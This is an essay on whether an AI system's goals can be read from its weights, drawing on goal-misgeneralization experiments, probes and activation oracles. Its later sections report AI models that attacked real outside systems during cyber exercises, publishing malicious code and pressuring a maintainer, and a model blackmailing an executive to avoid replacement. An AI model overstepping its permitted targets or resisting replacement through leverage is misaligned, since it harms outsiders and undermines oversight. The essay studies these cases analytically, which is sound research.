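Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its policy for any input, even one nobody has tried, and can simulate the network in as many environments as they like. This makes Amin and Singh's unlimited experimenter more realistic. But the formula for the rewards that fit a policy already assumes that we know the policy perfectly, so if we use the weights only to calculate what the network would do, we still can't tell which of those rewards is right.

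But the weights may contain more than the policy. Cao and colleagues show that if we know the environment, the policy and the value function, only one reward is possible. Suppose an inspector found v in the trolley controller's activations, with room 1 worth 2.44 more than room 2. With the original wiring, this would show that the controller wants room 1 and doesn't care which action it takes, but with the swapped wiring, the same values would imply an extra reward of 4.39 for choosing L, which is implausible for a controller trained to reach room 1. The sensible response is to look for the controller's own model of where L leads and use that in the formula instead of the real transition probabilities. The policy, the values and the model would then all come from inside the controller, and together they would fix a reward.

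This is probably the best argument for internalism that these theorems offer, but it has two limits. First, a network may not contain a separate value function or world model. The trolley's controller, for example, could do its job with a single number, the probability of choosing L. Second, the reward would be for "state 1" in the controller's own labels, and we would still have to follow the wire from the camera to find out which room that is.

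Researchers have begun to look for goals inside language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to search for representations related to an agent's goal, so it doesn't have to assume that the agent is maximising a reward. *IR³* (2026) stays closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a separate network to distinguish a language model's answers before and after training on human feedback, and treats the result as an estimate of the reward the model learned. Other rewards would explain the change equally well, as the paper notes.

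Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model prompts that listed several tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information from one part of a text to another) whose outputs showed which task the model would do next. A description generated from these outputs was right about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, before the model had started the task, and more than 90% of the time a few tokens later. When they copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task in C++, with different code.

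This evidence appears before the behaviour does, so it goes beyond anything we could learn by watching the model. It also helps with a case like the medical AI, where we want to know which of two internal states a system is in. But the experimenters had written the tasks into the prompt, so they already knew the possible goals and what the words referred to. Sen Sharma and colleagues also argue that the model keeps rereading the prompt to work out what remains to be done, rather than carrying its goal forward as it writes. If so, an inspector who had only the weights would find the mechanism for pursuing whatever task a prompt contains, but would need the prompt to know which task that was.

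## Experiments on trained networks

Sen Sharma and colleagues could tell which task a coding model would do next partly because they had written the tasks into its prompt. When a goal comes from training instead, researchers have to work out what it is. Some of the best-known attempts date from 2022 and use a simple video game called CoinRun.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally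 ran past it to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck on the way.

Success rates can make the problem look smaller than it is. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. But a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. Its agent scored almost exactly the same with the coin visible or invisible.

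Agents learned to pursue the coin more reliably when its position varied more in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to go to it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere.

Internalism and historical theories give different accounts of what the original agent wanted while the coin was still at the end. An internalist will probably say that it wanted to go right all along and that the new levels revealed this. On a historical theory, perhaps it wanted the coin, because the points came from the coin, and failed to get it in the new levels. Shah and colleagues use a definition that gives a third answer. They count a goal as consistent with a setting if the agent's behaviour there amounts to doing that task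 well. By this definition, the agent has both goals in the training levels but only the goal of going right in the new ones. They conclude that there is "no unique revealed objective", because goals in their sense depend on the environment.

Although that sounds like externalism, their definition describes behaviour and doesn't require the agent to have anything like a desire. An internalist can accept all of it and add that the new levels only ruled out one of two explanations.

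Armstrong and colleagues show that choosing between the two can take very little information. Their company's algorithm used 50 of the new levels, without any scores, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then pick the correct one by comparing a typical winning picture for each. After that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that aimed for the average of the two candidates. The training data fitted both candidates, so a person had to supply the information that decided between them.

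### Two goals in one network

The theorems on inferring goals suggested that an inspector might do better by finding an agent's own estimates of how good each state is. The CoinRun agents had such estimates. One output of their networks, the *actor*, chose the moves, and the other, the *critic*, predicted how many points were still to come. During training, the critic's predictions guided changes to the actor.

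Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An inspector who had examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end of the level.

The experimenters then made the wall permeable. If the agent had wanted to be at the wall, it would have stopped there. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. So the actor's behaviour fitted the goal of moving right, while the critic's predictions fitted the goal of reaching the wall, and neither goal involved the coin.

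This result suggests that a network's policy and its critic's values may reflect different goals, so combining them may not reveal what the network wants. An internalist can reply that the critic no longer helps control the agent, since deleting it after training would not change how the agent plays. That is a good reply, and the architecture alone supports it. But in this case, only testing in a new environment revealed that the critic was misleading.

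In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the coin inside a CoinRun agent. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure what to do. The agent rarely did this when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. It did so mostly at the right-hand wall, where training levels had always ended.

Two helpers were then trained to decide when the expert should take over. One took the screen as input, and the other took only the agent's activations from the layer just before its output.

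| What the helper saw | Calls for help with a coin present | Calls for help with no coin |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The second helper seemed to respond to ledges rather than coins. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, because the helper may have missed a representation of the coin, and earlier layers may have carried information that the last ones dropped, but it fits the invisible-coin result.

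If they are right, the internals count strongly against one candidate goal, because it is hard to see how an agent could want a coin it cannot register. A historical theorist could still say that the agent's urge to go right is *for* the coin, just as a frog's urge to snap at dark specks is for food. Trinh and colleagues also knew in advance to look for the coin, because levels with moved coins had already shown that the agent ignored it.

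### Colour, shape and channels

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to guide its choice more than shape did.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Most of the first 100 also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many of them chose a green line over the gem, as if they now cared more about shape than colour.

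The explanation lies in how the agents receive pictures. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Bright line | Bright line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Bright gem | Bright gem | Nothing |
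| Red line | Bright line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Bright line | Nothing |

An agent can find the yellow line by watching only the red channel or only the green one. Suppose it watches the green one. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it can see only the gem, so it appears to prefer yellow things. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both, and the line looks exactly like its goal in training, so it appears to prefer lines.

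Channels don't fully explain the agents' preferences. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the gem to a red line, but the relationship was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line, then the red line, then the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

Chance determined which channel an agent used. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and selected the training mazes. When choosing between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

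These results favour the internalist in one respect. Agents with nearly the same training pursued different objects in the same maze, so the difference must have been in their weights. Someone who thinks training fixes goals has to say all of these agents wanted the yellow line and only differed in how they recognised it.

These experiments also give the externalist a new example. If somebody swaps the camera's red and green connections, an agent that used to head for green lines will head for red ones, although its weights are the same. The tendency it shares with all its copies is to approach whatever is bright in its second channel.

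Ramanauskas and Şimşek reached their conclusions by testing agents with new objects, not by examining the weights. The way the pictures encode colour, which is a fact about the interface, explained the results.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

All of these tests change the environment and see what the agent does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this approach to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

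To apply this to a machine, an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the machine changes its behaviour. By this test, the original CoinRun agent didn't intend to get the coin, because it keeps running to the end even with the coin directly in front of it. An agent with more varied training changes course, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began dropping hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. So by this test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

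In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional.

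The test can't distinguish between these because it assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They illustrate the role of belief with the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An observer who knows that the pedestrian is the uncle could easily misread what Louis intended.

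The same problem arises for the model that maximises resolved complaints. Suppose an experimenter guarantees that every customer is satisfied, but the company counts a complaint as resolved only when an employee closes the file. The model keeps working, and the experimenter concludes that it never intended to resolve complaints. To choose the right outcome to guarantee, the experimenter needs the company's definition, which is not in the weights.

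An agent may also fail to adapt to a change it could detect. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose the wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent's input included its past scores, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

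### A language model in a maze

In the CoinRun studies, researchers mostly inferred goals from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural evidence with a detailed study of the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a maze as text, with one token for each square, and instructions to move to a goal square one step at a time. The text always showed the whole maze.

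The experimenters gave the model ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, which varied in size and wall density. In the smallest mazes 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path, and in the largest 78.7%. They also reflected and rotated the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as moving right.

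Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Of its mistaken moves, 75% were towards the key. A third type of maze had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. An indifferent agent would presumably have done so about half the time.

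The experimenters suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, both the training and the prompt contributed to what it pursued. This resembles another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, whose agent earned points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and later, in mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Unlike GPT-OSS-20B, which had read about keys, the earlier agent had needed them to earn points during training.

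The experimenters trained probes to predict, from the model's activations and the coordinates of a square, whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network used as a probe got about 70% of squares right. On mazes where it got 75.7%, a simpler, linear probe got only 39.1%, so the model apparently doesn't store the map in a simple form. The neural network probe was good at finding the general area of the goal but often marked several neighbouring squares as well. Its best guess was within two steps of the goal on average, even in the largest mazes.

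This map helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the probe's map. Some of that agreement could be luck, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves are often on a shortest path. Still, the result supports the idea that the model was sometimes heading for the goal but represented its location incorrectly.

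A second set of probes was used to predict the model's next ten moves. The best one got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model had reasoned about the maze, and 66.5% from activations recorded afterwards. Guessing would give 25%. Before the reasoning, the same probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to read from the activations, but the longer plan and the map were harder to read. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

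None of this shows that the model used the map. When the experimenters replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. As with the rat's place cells, a map alone also doesn't show whether the model wants to reach the marked square or avoid it. In this experiment, the prompt showed which.

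### Where the labels come from

Someone who trains a probe has to supply the right answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe that reads grammar, for which the right answers are the words' parts of speech. In the maze study, the labels "agent", "goal" and "wall" came from the experimenters' copy of the maze, and the labels for the plans came from the moves the model later made.

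Suppose two companies use GPT-OSS-20B to steer a robot round a warehouse. One warehouse is laid out as the text shows, and the other is its mirror image, where the command LEFT sends the robot right. The model gets the same text and gives the same commands in both, so its activations are also the same. If the warehouse is 15 columns wide, a probe trained with labels from the first may place the robot in column 3, while one trained with labels from the second places it in column 13. The two probes are equally accurate, each in its own building, and the activations could not show which building the robot is in.

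The activations limit which labels will work. A probe trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new mazes.

Goals are even harder to label. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a study in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish networks that had received sparse feedback during training from those that had received frequent feedback. Xu and Rivera took sparse feedback to be the mark of a goal-directed network. Even a perfect classifier would identify goal-directed networks only if that assumption were true. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a probe could distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain time.

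Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the same difficulty for probes meant to detect deception. In their example, a dog whines at the door, and when its owner lets it out, it plays in the garden. It may have wanted the owner to believe that it needed the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend testing language models similarly, by changing the scenario slightly and checking whether the model's actions change as its supposed beliefs and aims would predict. They think the answer may sometimes be underdetermined for current models.

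If they are right, a detector that reads activations can't fully replace behavioural tests, because its developers need those tests to decide which examples count as deception. Once they have reliable examples, though, the detector might catch deception that doesn't show in the model's behaviour.

### Othello under another name

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over enemy discs trapped in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable move, and it receives no information about the rules. Yet probes can read the discs' positions from its activations. When experimenters change the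 activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions change accordingly.

Whether a network trained on a different game with the same structure would differ inside depends on what changes. Suppose one Othello club labels columns with letters and rows with numbers, and another does the reverse. The move "A4" then refers to different squares in the two clubs. But Othello's rules and starting position stay the same when we flip the board along its diagonal, so every legal game in one club's notation is also legal in the other's. The same file of games could therefore come from either club, and training on it with the same random seed would produce exactly the same network. A probe for the square "A4" would be equally accurate for both clubs, though it would describe a different square in each.

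If we scramble the tokens, the networks will differ only slightly. Token numbers connect to the rest of the network through tables of weights at its input and output. If we also shuffle the rows of those tables before training starts, training on the scrambled game will produce the same network as before, except that those rows will be in a different order.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on both ordinary Othello and Iago, a version with scrambled tokens. They then compared the directions in the activations that represented the same square in each game. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.03, no better than chance. After a single rotation of the whole set of directions, it rose to 0.98, compared with about 0.68 when the same procedure is applied to random directions. When they applied one such rotation to the network's activations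 during an Othello game, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. So the network had learned the same structure for both games, and its two representations differed mainly by a rotation.

This is good evidence that internals can fix the *structure* of what a network represents, and can even favour one description of that structure over another. Chawla and colleagues note that linear probes work well on Othello-GPT when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", whereas earlier probes for black and white discs had to be more complicated. But the structure doesn't determine what the squares are, or whether there is a board at all.

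Another of their experiments comes closer to a real case of wide content. They trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Some lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. After such a list, the network's activations are the same whichever game the moves came from, so no probe could read the true board from them. The network does best by predicting a mixture of the moves legal in each game. An internalist can reasonably say that the network represents its own uncertainty, which is the same in both cases, and an externalist can add that it is playing on only one of the two boards.

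Othello-GPT learns to make legal moves and not to win, so these experiments are about world models. They tell us little about goals.

### Reading objectives in 2026

Researchers have begun to train networks to describe other networks' activations in ordinary language. *PRISM* (2026) describes one that lists the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals currently steering a model. Earlier methods often found only a few of the instructions, ran separate ones together, or reported objectives that weren't there. PRISM finds considerably more of the instructions. But the developers of such a network need a separate record of the model's real instructions to know that it has missed or invented an objective.

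An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text that produced them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses one to examine models that deny having hidden goals. The oracle was trained on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning gave each copy its hidden goal, so the copies' activations differed slightly from its training data. It also answered a multiple-choice question whose options the experimenters had to write.

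The tool used to read a network's activations can itself be a source of error. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) considers models that avoid saying a secret word. An ordinary oracle could recover the word from their activations even though the models never wrote it. But an oracle with extra training on a particular model can develop a blind spot for that model's secret word. So two oracles can give different reports about the same activations. The experimenters could recognise the blind spot because they had chosen the word.

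*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses ten probes to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. That belief may affect which goals the model acts on, though it isn't itself a goal. Some of the probes compare activations on test prompts with activations on prompts from ordinary use. The others use examples of the model's reasoning that a second language model labelled.

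| Method | What it reads | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| *PRISM* | Current instructions and objectives | A separately trained interpreter, and a record of the real instructions to check it against |
| *Telling FIBS* (the oracle) | Denials of hidden goals | Training on the original model, and a question with fixed answers |
| *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | A secret word | The experimenters' knowledge of the word |
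| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | Whether the model thinks it is in a test | Prompts sorted into tests and ordinary use, and another model's judgements |

The last column is mainly about how people find out what a model represents, so most of it isn't a problem for an internalist. Someone learning to read Linear B also needs outside help, but that help doesn't change what the tablets mean.

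The last row includes whether the model is actually in a test or in ordinary use, which its activations may not reveal. Two copies of a model could receive the same prompt, one in each situation, and have the same activations. A perfect probe would give the same answer for both, because it reads only the model's representation of its situation. To find out which copy is being tested, we have to look at what each copy's outputs are connected to.

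## Models that take the real world for a simulation

In 2026 two organisations reported tests in which AI models that were supposed to attack practice targets acted on real outside systems instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had another in July. In the most serious cases, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

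### What the testers told the models

All five incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, from a target computer. Anthropic's prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had turned internet access on deliberately. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

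| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Broke into another organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and altered a real company's user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
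| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a stranger's machine | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | Submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer | Simulated "personas" |

In all five incidents, the model treated somebody else's property as part of the exercise. A model could make this mistake without thinking that its target was simulated.

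Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said this in only about 1% of cases. It thought the outside machines that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise. The machines probably were automated, but Anthropic believes they were scanners belonging to real security companies.

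The research model ran tests and reasoned at length about where it was, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It had counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy counted 66% of the same observations.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident and called the problem "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Some of its answers gave the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported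 the conclusion that let the attack continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated.

### Telling the model that its target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier progress. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and inserted up to 16 statements indicating, directly or indirectly, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A program without internet access simulated the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

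With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the original attack did no real-world harm.

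When Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence of a real target just before the model committed to publishing the package, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. One line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

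The position of the information may partly explain why one line worked when 16 statements didn't. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI put its additions in a summary, after which the model could take many turns.

### This machine or this exercise

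Did Mythos 5 want to get into a security company's database, or did it want to finish an exercise?

Suppose Anthropic had also run a second copy of Mythos 5 in a properly isolated test, connected to a replica of the internet that gave exactly the same replies. The two copies would have the same activations and send the same commands. On the wide reading, the first copy wants to get into a real company's database and the second wants to get into a mock-up. On the narrow reading, both want the flag and are trying to get it through whatever is at the other end of the connection.

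The wide reading depends on where the connection led and who owned the machine there. On a historical theory, it also depends on which systems the model's training was about. The narrow reading depends on none of these facts, but it does depend on the prompt, because the task of finding a flag is set there and not in the weights. Whether the narrow goal has been met also depends on which piece of data the organisers chose as the flag and which ways of getting it they would accept. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the acceptable ways of getting the flag were only in the organisers' plans.

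The two readings are compatible. Someone who mistakes a real bank for a film set and walks out with the money wanted to play a scene, but also wanted to pick up *that* money. The bank will care more that they wanted that money, but predicting what they will do tomorrow requires knowing that they wanted to play a scene.

There is good evidence that the models broke into the machines only as a means of completing the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it. In a replay, Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. From the point where its original target had gone offline, the model used this option every time, within four turns. If it had wanted to break into other people's systems for its own sake, it would have had a reason to continue. Anthropic also found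 no sign that any of the four models had goals beyond the assigned task.

### Differences in goal and differences in belief

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a drone delivering a pizza. If its map labels a motorway as the destination, it will set the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is harmless. Someone watching the drone might wrongly conclude that it wanted to block the road. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

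Replays can help to separate the two, because different goals predict different reactions to the news that a target is real.

| What the model wants | What should happen as it becomes clearer that the target is real |
|---|---|
| To finish the exercise without harming outsiders | Attacks become rarer |
| To finish the exercise using only permitted targets | Attacks continue until somebody says that the target is off limits |
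| To finish the exercise at any cost | Attacks continue |
| To harm outsiders | Attacks become more common |

Opus 4.7 fits the second row well. It engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

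The research model is closer to the first row. It had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when Anthropic started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. None of the models fits the last row.

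Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. AISI's 16 additions made no difference to its attacks, which suggests the third row, but an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. Perhaps it wanted to avoid harming outsiders, and the additions changed what it said but not what it believed. Or perhaps it had no single belief about the maintainer, and treated him as real when answering questions but as simulated when working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long tasks. If it did hold both beliefs, there may be no fact about which was the true one, on an interpretive theory such as Dennett's.

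The meaning of "simulated" in the model's reasoning is also uncertain. Anthropic found a small share of training episodes, about 0.025% for Mythos 5, in which the model's reasoning justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was simulated. The website was in fact simulated, so the thought "this is simulated" occurred both when the model was on a mock website and when it went on with the action, just as the frog's flies were also food. If the thought persisted because it tracked mock websites, it was false during the incident. But it may have persisted because it let the model continue, in which case it functioned more as permission than as a belief about the surroundings. Anthropic also found that such episodes became rarer during training, which counts against the idea that training rewarded them.

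In an earlier experiment, a model's behaviour differed greatly with its judgement about whether its situation was real. Anthropic's 2025 study of *agentic misalignment* made Claude Opus 4 the email assistant of a fictional company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the instructions asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it judged the scenario real, and in 6.5% of those in which it judged the scenario a test.

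The weights were the same in every run, so the difference in behaviour need not reflect a difference in standing goals. The model may always have wanted to avoid replacement and seen nothing to gain from blackmail in a test. Or it may also have wanted to look well behaved, and acted on that goal when it suspected that testers were watching. An internalist can accept either explanation, since the model's judgement about whether it was in a test was internal. The experimenters didn't control that judgement, so whatever made the model suspicious may separately have made it cautious.

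In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, models that called their surroundings simulated went ahead. This is probably because believing "my targets are fake" is different from believing "someone is testing my conduct". Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, but raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs whose reasoning they examined. The newer Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver such code in 0.3% of its runs and was much more likely to suspect an alignment test. It may have better goals, or it may only be better at recognising tests of them.

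### A brain in a vat

Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to call things simulated because so many of their training environments were simulations. An old thought experiment raises the possibility that a network trained only in simulations could not have goals about anything outside them.

In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, where a computer gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. Nobody designed the computer, so there isn't a programmer who has seen a tree. When the brain thinks "there is a tree", Putnam argues, its thought isn't about trees, because nothing connects the brain to trees. At most the thought is about the states of the computer that produce its experiences of trees. For the same reason, its word "vat" doesn't refer to the vat it is in. So if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.

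The agents that learned to play CoinRun are a fairly close match to Putnam's case. If such an agent wants coins at all, it wants the coins in the game, which are entries in a computer's memory. Putnam's argument implies that if we connected the agent to a robot in a room full of real coins, it would not at first want them. The match is imperfect because the game's designers had real coins in mind. Flight simulators have a similar connection to real aircraft, and it would be strange to say that pilots trained only in simulators had learned nothing about planes.

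Mythos 5 is less like Putnam's brain, because it also learned from text that people wrote about real computers. If a language model's words can refer at all, its word "internet" presumably refers to the real one. Mythos 5 could therefore think that it was in a simulation, which Putnam's brain could not, and this thought was false simply because it wasn't in one. But some of its habits of action came from mock websites. A historical theorist who assigns goals to one behaviour at a time might say that Mythos 5 could talk about real accounts, but that some of its ways of dealing with accounts were for dealing with mock ones.

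Chalmers thinks that simulated objects are real objects made of bits. On this view, people who had always lived in a simulation would have mostly true beliefs. They would be right that there are trees around them, and would be missing only the fact that trees are ultimately digital. A newcomer who said there were trees around would be wrong, because their word "tree" refers to the trees they grew up with, and the simulation contains none of those. For some kinds of thing, though, a virtual version still belongs to the kind. A virtual calculator is a calculator because it calculates, whereas a virtual kitten isn't a kitten.

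Servers and databases seem to be more like calculators than kittens, in that the mock database in an exercise is a genuine database, made of the same sort of stuff as the one Mythos 5 got into. It is a mock-up because its records aren't about real customers and nobody depends on it. Those facts are about its relations to people, and even a perfect inspection of its contents might not reveal them. So a model that wants to avoid real targets has a wide goal, because whether it succeeds depends on how the target is related to people.

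### Slow switching

If a network's goals were about simulated things during training, they might come to be about real things after it had worked with those for long enough. Philosophers call this *slow switching*. In the version Burge discussed in 1988, somebody moves a person from Earth to Twin Earth without the person noticing. The traveller's thoughts are still about water at first, but after years of drinking, buying and discussing the local liquid, they are about that liquid instead. Moving the traveller back would eventually reverse the change.

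The change is gradual because the content of a thought depends on a long pattern of dealings with things and other speakers, and one glass of XYZ hardly affects that pattern. It is hard to say when the switch is complete, and it is unclear whether the traveller loses the old concept, keeps it alongside the new one, or ends up with a mixture of the two.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 run reached the real internet at action 30 and ended at action 1,881, so about 98% of its actions came after the switch. The model's weights were fixed, but an informational theorist could say that by the end, the phrase "simulated internet" in its reasoning had come to refer to the real internet and described it wrongly. A historical theorist would say that the model's contents had not changed, because nothing had selected it for its results on the real internet, just as the two-bitser's target was still US quarters when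 it arrived in Panama. On this view, the contents might change in a later version if developers trained it on records of work with real systems.

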